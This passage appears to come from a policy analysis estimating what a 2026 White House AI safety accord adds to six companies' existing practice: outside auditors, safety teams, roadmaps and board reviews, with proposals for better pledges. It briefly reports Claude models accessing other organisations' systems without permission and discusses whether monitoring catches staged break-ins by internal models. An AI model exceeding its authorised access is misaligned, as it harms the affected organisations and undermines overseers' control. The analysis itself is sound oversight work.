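The last promise is the weakest, because the White House wrote that each company "will aim to" have its committee meet, as quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The dates are also in an odd order, since a company can hire its auditor a month before it has the standards that the auditor is supposed to check. The auditor has no deadline for finishing, so the board committee could hold its first review before an audit is complete.

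### When the accord could first have had an effect

*‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026) reports that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, pitched the idea at a state dinner for China's president and then drafted the text. The Chinese president was in Washington the week before the signing, so the cut-off date is about 20 September 2026. Anything a company was doing before then belongs in the baseline. This cut-off is much clearer than the one for the 2023 commitments.

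Zuckerberg told reporters that the leaders had drafted the principles together (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). The companies that had to keep the promises helped write them, so they had little reason to include anything they would find difficult. Meta had run a similar arrangement before, under a 2019 settlement with the Federal Trade Commission that required privacy compliance officers, an outside assessor and an independent privacy committee of its board.

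These companies were also under several pressures besides the accord in late 2026. Mascellino notes that Anthropic had reported four cases in which its Claude models got into other organisations' systems without permission, and that Meta and OpenAI had disclosed incidents of their own. OpenAI faced a class-action lawsuit over the Hugging Face break-in. In its share prospectus, Anthropic warned investors of "significant and unpredictable legal claims". Any of these could lead a board to ask for an outside audit.

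The government was applying pressure in other ways too. In June, it used export controls to force two of Anthropic's models off the market. By early August, according to the Center for American Progress, a think tank, it had finished a voluntary framework for the most capable models but declined to publish it.

The task force is harder to classify. *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026) reports that the White House launched it to put the accord into practice, so its work on the accord's deadlines is part of the accord's effect. But the task force also told labs to report incidents, which the accord does not mention, and it started work in October with a 120-day deadline, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). If the 120 days began in mid-October, they end two weeks after the accord's last deadline. Some of what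 companies do in January may be preparation for whatever the task force does next.

### What each signatory already had

Rugaber and colleagues did not say which companies were already taking which of the promised steps, so the inventory below goes through them one by one. All six companies had published a safety framework by the end of 2025, so each had at least described some internal controls.

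| Company | Outside checks | Internal safety staff | Board |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Government testing since 2024; outside review of risk reports in some circumstances | Responsible Scaling Officer and supporting teams | Approves changes to the RSP |
| OpenAI | Outside red-teamers since 2022; government testing since 2024 | Safety Advisory Group and safety teams | Safety and security committee, formed in 2024 |
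| Google | Government testing agreement in 2026; signed the EU's Code of Practice | Safety staff, with an unnamed "governance function" in charge | Independent audit committee |
| Meta | Outside red-teamers since 2023; refused to sign the EU Code | Staff who test models under its framework | Independent audit and privacy committees |
| xAI | Government testing agreement in 2026; dropped a draft promise of outside tests in 2025 | Little public detail | Now under SpaceX's board |
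| Nvidia | Promised in 2023 to use outside experts in red-teaming | Little public detail | Independent audit committee |

The government tests are less relevant to the auditor promise than they look. Under the 2026 agreements, a government institute evaluates models before release and studies them afterwards, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). The accord's auditor is supposed to check the company rather than the model, for instance by finding out whether its monitoring system would notice a model breaking into someone else's computer. A lab could have years of experience with government tests without ever having had this kind of audit.

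OpenAI had already supported outside assessment in principle. Its June 2026 blueprint for a federal law assumed that private assessors would examine developers (Khan, 2026, *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*). A proposal for a law is weaker evidence than a contract with an auditor, because a company may accept a duty only if its rivals must too.

The EU Code's safety chapter also has companies assign responsibility for overseeing, monitoring and checking how they manage serious risks, and a board committee can do the overseeing. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed the whole Code, and xAI signed only the safety chapter. The accord's structure therefore partly repeats what these four had already promised in Europe, although the Code lets them use internal checks in some cases where the accord calls for an outside auditor.

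The promise to meet and update standards was not new for four of the signatories, because Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI already belonged to the Frontier Model Forum.

### Estimates for each company

The next table gives the probability, in per cent, that each company will have done each thing by 31 January 2027, first without the accord and then with it. These are guesses based on the inventory, and another evaluator could reasonably change many of them by 20 points. The auditor column covers any outside body hired to check whether the company's safety controls work. The board column covers a review of those controls by an independent committee, whether or not the committee mentions the accord.

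| Company | Team | Auditor | Public roadmap | Minimum standards | Board review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 98 → 99 | 80 → 95 | 60 → 95 | 95 → 98 | 60 → 90 |
| OpenAI | 98 → 99 | 70 → 95 | 50 → 95 | 95 → 98 | 80 → 90 |
| Google | 95 → 99 | 50 → 90 | 30 → 90 | 90 → 95 | 35 → 80 |
| Meta | 85 → 95 | 30 → 85 | 20 → 90 | 80 → 90 | 35 → 80 |
| xAI | 60 → 85 | 20 → 65 | 10 → 75 | 60 → 80 | 10 → 40 |
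| Nvidia | 50 → 75 | 10 → 70 | 10 → 65 | 50 → 75 | 20 → 70 |
| **Average** | **81 → 92** | **43 → 83** | **30 → 85** | **78 → 89** | **40 → 75** |

The commitments to an internal team and to minimum standards mostly restate existing practice, and each has an average effect of 11 points. About three quarters of the effect on teams comes from xAI and Nvidia. The accord can hardly have added a safety team at Anthropic or OpenAI, because both companies already had several.

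The roadmap has the largest estimated effect, 55 points, but like the frameworks that companies rushed out before the Paris summit, it may only describe what engineers were already planning. Anthropic already had a public roadmap of safety goals under its RSP. An evaluator should credit the accord for publication, but wait for evidence that plans changed before giving it credit for that too.

The board review scores 35 points. Google, Meta and Nvidia can keep this promise with little effort by adding an item to the agenda of their audit committees. Directors on those committees may know a lot about accounts but very little about AI, so they could complete a review on time and find nothing.

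The auditor promise has an average effect of 40 points. That is the right figure for Google and a poor description of most of the others:

| Company | Effect on the chance of having an auditor |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | +15 points |
| OpenAI | +25 points |
| Google | +40 points |
| xAI | +45 points |
| Meta | +55 points |
| Nvidia | +60 points |

The accord's effect differs so much between companies that it looks like a restatement of existing practice at Anthropic and a success at Nvidia. The average also gives an auditor at Nvidia the same weight as one at OpenAI, although Nvidia mainly sells chips and could argue that its own models are not advanced enough for the accord to cover them. If Anthropic and OpenAI each account for 30% of the danger from frontier models, Google for 25% and the other three for 5% each, weighting by danger lowers the average effect from 40 points to 30, because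 the accord changes least at the companies whose models pose the most danger.

### Which conclusions survive a different baseline

The baselines are the weakest part of these estimates. The table below changes the baseline while keeping the probability of having an auditor under the accord the same. The low baseline assumes that the summer's break-ins would soon have dropped out of the news. The high one assumes that lawsuits, investors and European regulators would have pushed most companies to hire an auditor anyway.

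| Company | With the accord | Low baseline | Middle baseline | High baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 95% | 65% | 80% | 95% |
| OpenAI | 95% | 50% | 70% | 90% |
| Google | 90% | 30% | 50% | 80% |
| Meta | 85% | 15% | 30% | 60% |
| xAI | 65% | 5% | 20% | 45% |
| Nvidia | 70% | 5% | 10% | 40% |
| **Average effect** | | **+55 points** | **+40 points** | **+15 points** |

In every column, the accord has a larger effect at Nvidia than at Anthropic, and the average effect is positive. In the high column, though, the effect is zero at Anthropic and only five points at OpenAI.

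We cannot say whether the accord will be the main reason signatories have auditors. The accord accounts for about two thirds of the expected hiring under the low baseline and less than a fifth under the high one.

The compliance figures could be wrong too. If Nvidia is no more reliable than the Seoul signatories that started without a safety framework, its chance of hiring an auditor under the accord is 54% instead of 70%. With the middle baseline, the accord would still raise that chance by 44 points, so the comparison with Anthropic doesn't depend on Nvidia being more reliable than those signatories.

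These estimates are for the end of January 2027. If the companies would have hired auditors by 2028 anyway, the accord will only have brought the hiring forward by about a year.

### What an auditor would be able to do

Hiring an auditor matters only if the auditor can find problems and get the company to fix them. Under the accord, the auditor assesses whether the controls are "operating as intended", so a company could pass with weak controls. If its monitoring is designed to check one conversation in a thousand and does so reliably, the auditor could truthfully report that the control works.

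Two people who sell audits have complained about the lack of rules for auditors. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, calls this a giant loophole and asks who audits the auditors. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026) argues that a credible market would stop auditors who don't do the work properly from undercutting those who do. Both have an interest in rules that would favour established firms, but carbon markets had similar trouble even with accredited auditors.

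Anthropic has the highest baseline in the table, but *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations* (Aswad, 2026) questions whether the company's approach to independent evaluation will create meaningful oversight. An evaluator should therefore make a second estimate, for an auditor with enough access and independence to be useful.

Suppose 30% of the auditors that companies hire because of the accord can examine unreleased models and internal records, and half of those can publish their findings without the company's approval. The effect on useful audits is then:

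40 points × 0.3 × 0.5 = 6 points

This is the most important number in the judgement and also the least certain. With the high baseline, it would be about two points. It could be negative if a lab that was going to give a specialist group broad access hires a conventional audit firm for a narrower job instead. It could also be higher if companies agree together on strong terms that each would have been afraid to accept alone, but the September and December texts give little reason to expect this, since they don't mention access or publication.

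An effect this small would be easy to cancel out. Suppose a law requiring proper audits would raise the share of companies with useful audits by 50 percentage points, and has a 30% chance of passing without the accord. By the formula in the previous section, the accord would do more harm than good if it cut that chance to below about 20%. The accord probably did not cause the Senate bill to fail on the day of the signing, but it has had little time to affect later bills.

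On present evidence, the accord will probably lead several companies to hire auditors sooner than they otherwise would and to involve their boards more. It will probably change little about how Anthropic and OpenAI control their models. There isn't yet good reason to think it will give outsiders much more ability to find and report serious problems.

### What would change the estimate in 2027

An evaluator should settle what would count as evidence before the companies make their announcements on 31 December.

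| What to look for | Would raise the estimated effect | Would lower it |
|---|---|---|
| When the company began talks with its auditor | After late September 2026 | Before the state dinner |
| Budget | New money for the audit after the signing | Money moved from outside testing that the company had planned |
| Scope | The auditor can judge whether the controls are strong enough | The auditor only checks that the company follows its own rules |
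| Access | Unreleased models, monitoring logs and private interviews with staff | Documents that the company selects |
| Publication | The auditor decides what to publish, apart from dangerous details | The company must approve every word, or only the board sees the report |
| Board records | A committee orders a change because of the audit | The committee notes the report and moves on |
| A costly finding | The company delays a model because the auditor found a weak control | The company replaces the auditor or narrows the next contract |

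A delayed release would be the most informative of these. None of the dated promises requires a company to hold back a product, so companies could keep all of them without a binding case ever arising. If an auditor reported in June that a lab's monitoring was inadequate and the lab postponed a launch until it was fixed, that would be stronger evidence that the accord changes what labs do than six on-time announcements in December.

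Stan reports that Microsoft and Amazon attended the White House meeting but did not sign. They are the best available comparison because both have published safety frameworks, belong to the Frontier Model Forum and sell AI to many of the same customers as the signatories. If both hire comparable auditors by the middle of 2027, an evaluator should give more weight to the high baseline, where the average effect is 15 points. If neither does, the low baseline, where the average effect is 55 points, becomes more plausible.

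Two companies are too few to settle the question, and a difference-in-differences calculation on eight would be mostly noise. Because of possible spillovers, an evaluator would also have to find out why Microsoft or Amazon hired an auditor. The accord deserves some of the credit if Microsoft's customers started asking for audits in October and mentioned it, but the audit belongs in the baseline if Microsoft had already budgeted for it in July. The evaluator would also need to know why the two companies didn't sign, because a company that refused out of dislike for outside audits is a poor guide to what Google would have done without the accord.

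The rules could also change during the year. Daws reports that Jay Clayton, who chairs the task force, may let the industry set up its own body for safety and security standards. If that body decided who could audit and what auditors had to examine, the accord's effect on useful audits could be several times the six points estimated here. But if the signatories controlled the body and used it to approve lax audits, the effect could stay close to zero even though every company passed.

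### How to write a pledge that outsiders can judge

Much of the guesswork in this judgement comes from information that the companies have and could have published when they signed. A better pledge would contain four things: a statement of what the company was already doing, dates, the evidence it will publish, and review by someone outside the company. Here is how the auditor promise might look for a company with no auditor:

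| Part | The accord and its December dates | A version that outsiders could judge |
|---|---|---|
| Prior practice | Nothing | On 20 September 2026, we had no outside auditor of our safety controls and no budget for one |
| Dates | Hire by 31 December; no date for finishing | Hire by 31 December; finish the first audit by 30 June 2027 |
| Scope | Whether controls are "operating as intended" | Whether our monitoring catches at least 90% of staged break-in attempts by our most capable internal model |
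| Evidence | Reports to a board committee | The auditor publishes its findings by 31 July, leaving out only details that would help an attacker |
| If the company falls short | Nothing | We publish the reason within a week |

The statement of prior practice would help the most with additionality, because it lets an evaluator see at once whether a promise restates what the company already did. Pledges nearly always lack one. A company could understate its earlier work, so the outside reviewer should check the statement against budgets and contracts from before the cut-off date. The statement should also cover plans, so that a company that had already chosen an auditor would have to say so.

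Some companies would refuse to sign such a statement because it would show how little they were promising. This may be inconvenient for a government that wants many signatories, but losing a pledge that adds nothing does little harm. The more serious problem is that a company may have good reasons to put an existing practice in writing, such as protecting it from later budget cuts. The statement should let the company explain this, and evaluators should then judge the pledge by whether the practice lasts.

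Wang and colleagues, who scored the 2023 signatories, made recommendations about overly vague commitments, the division of work between companies, and public transparency. They want companies to disclose, without being asked, how they are keeping each commitment, in a form that others can verify. Such disclosure would have made the scores of zero in their study much easier to interpret.

Their point about the division of work applies to the accord. One company may make the chips, another train a model and a third sell access to it. Nvidia and OpenAI signed identical promises although they do very different things. A clearer accord would specify which company has to monitor a model when one signatory trained it and customers use it through another company's cloud. Otherwise each may assume, or claim, that the other is responsible.

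#### Third-party compliance reviews

Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Third-Party Compliance Reviews for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, propose that an independent outsider regularly assess whether a company is following its own safety framework. They consider six practical questions: who does the review, what information the reviewers see, how they judge compliance, what they disclose publicly, how the findings affect development and release, and when the reviews take place. For each question, they describe a minimal, a more ambitious and a comprehensive option, so a company could start with modest reviews and expand them.

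The accord settles only some of these questions. It requires an independent reviewer to test whether the controls work, and a board committee to make sure the company fixes any problems. It doesn't specify what the reviewers see, what the public learns or how often the reviews happen. Those were also the main unknowns in the estimate of useful audits, and the companies could settle them in the contracts they sign this month.

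Homewood and colleagues also discuss the drawbacks of the reviews. Reviewers need access to sensitive information, which gives thieves another way to get it. The reviews take money and staff time, and a bad report can damage a company's reputation. Other industries have ways to reduce these problems. For example, reviewers can work on the company's own premises and computers, and can publish a summary while giving the full report to the board.

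The financial cost matters much more for small developers. Google could easily afford a $2 million review, but a start-up might do more good by spending that money on several safety researchers. It would make sense to require less of companies whose models are well behind the frontier.

The risk to reputation is a stronger reason for companies to act together. METR's criticism of Anthropic's August risk report was public partly because Anthropic had let METR see internal data, while a lab that shared nothing faced no such criticism. If every signatory has a review of similar depth, the most open company no longer looks the worst. A joint accord could achieve this, unlike a single company's policy.

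Even with better access for reviewers, a company with a vague framework will pass a compliance review more easily than one with a demanding framework, so reviews could encourage companies to weaken their frameworks. Reviewers should therefore compare each framework with the previous version and report any promise that has disappeared.

Reviewers will also mostly learn whether a company kept its promises, which won't show what it would have done without them. But once they have access to the files, it would take little extra work to record when each safeguard began, who asked for it and what reason they gave. A company could add that task to its auditor's contract before the end of December.
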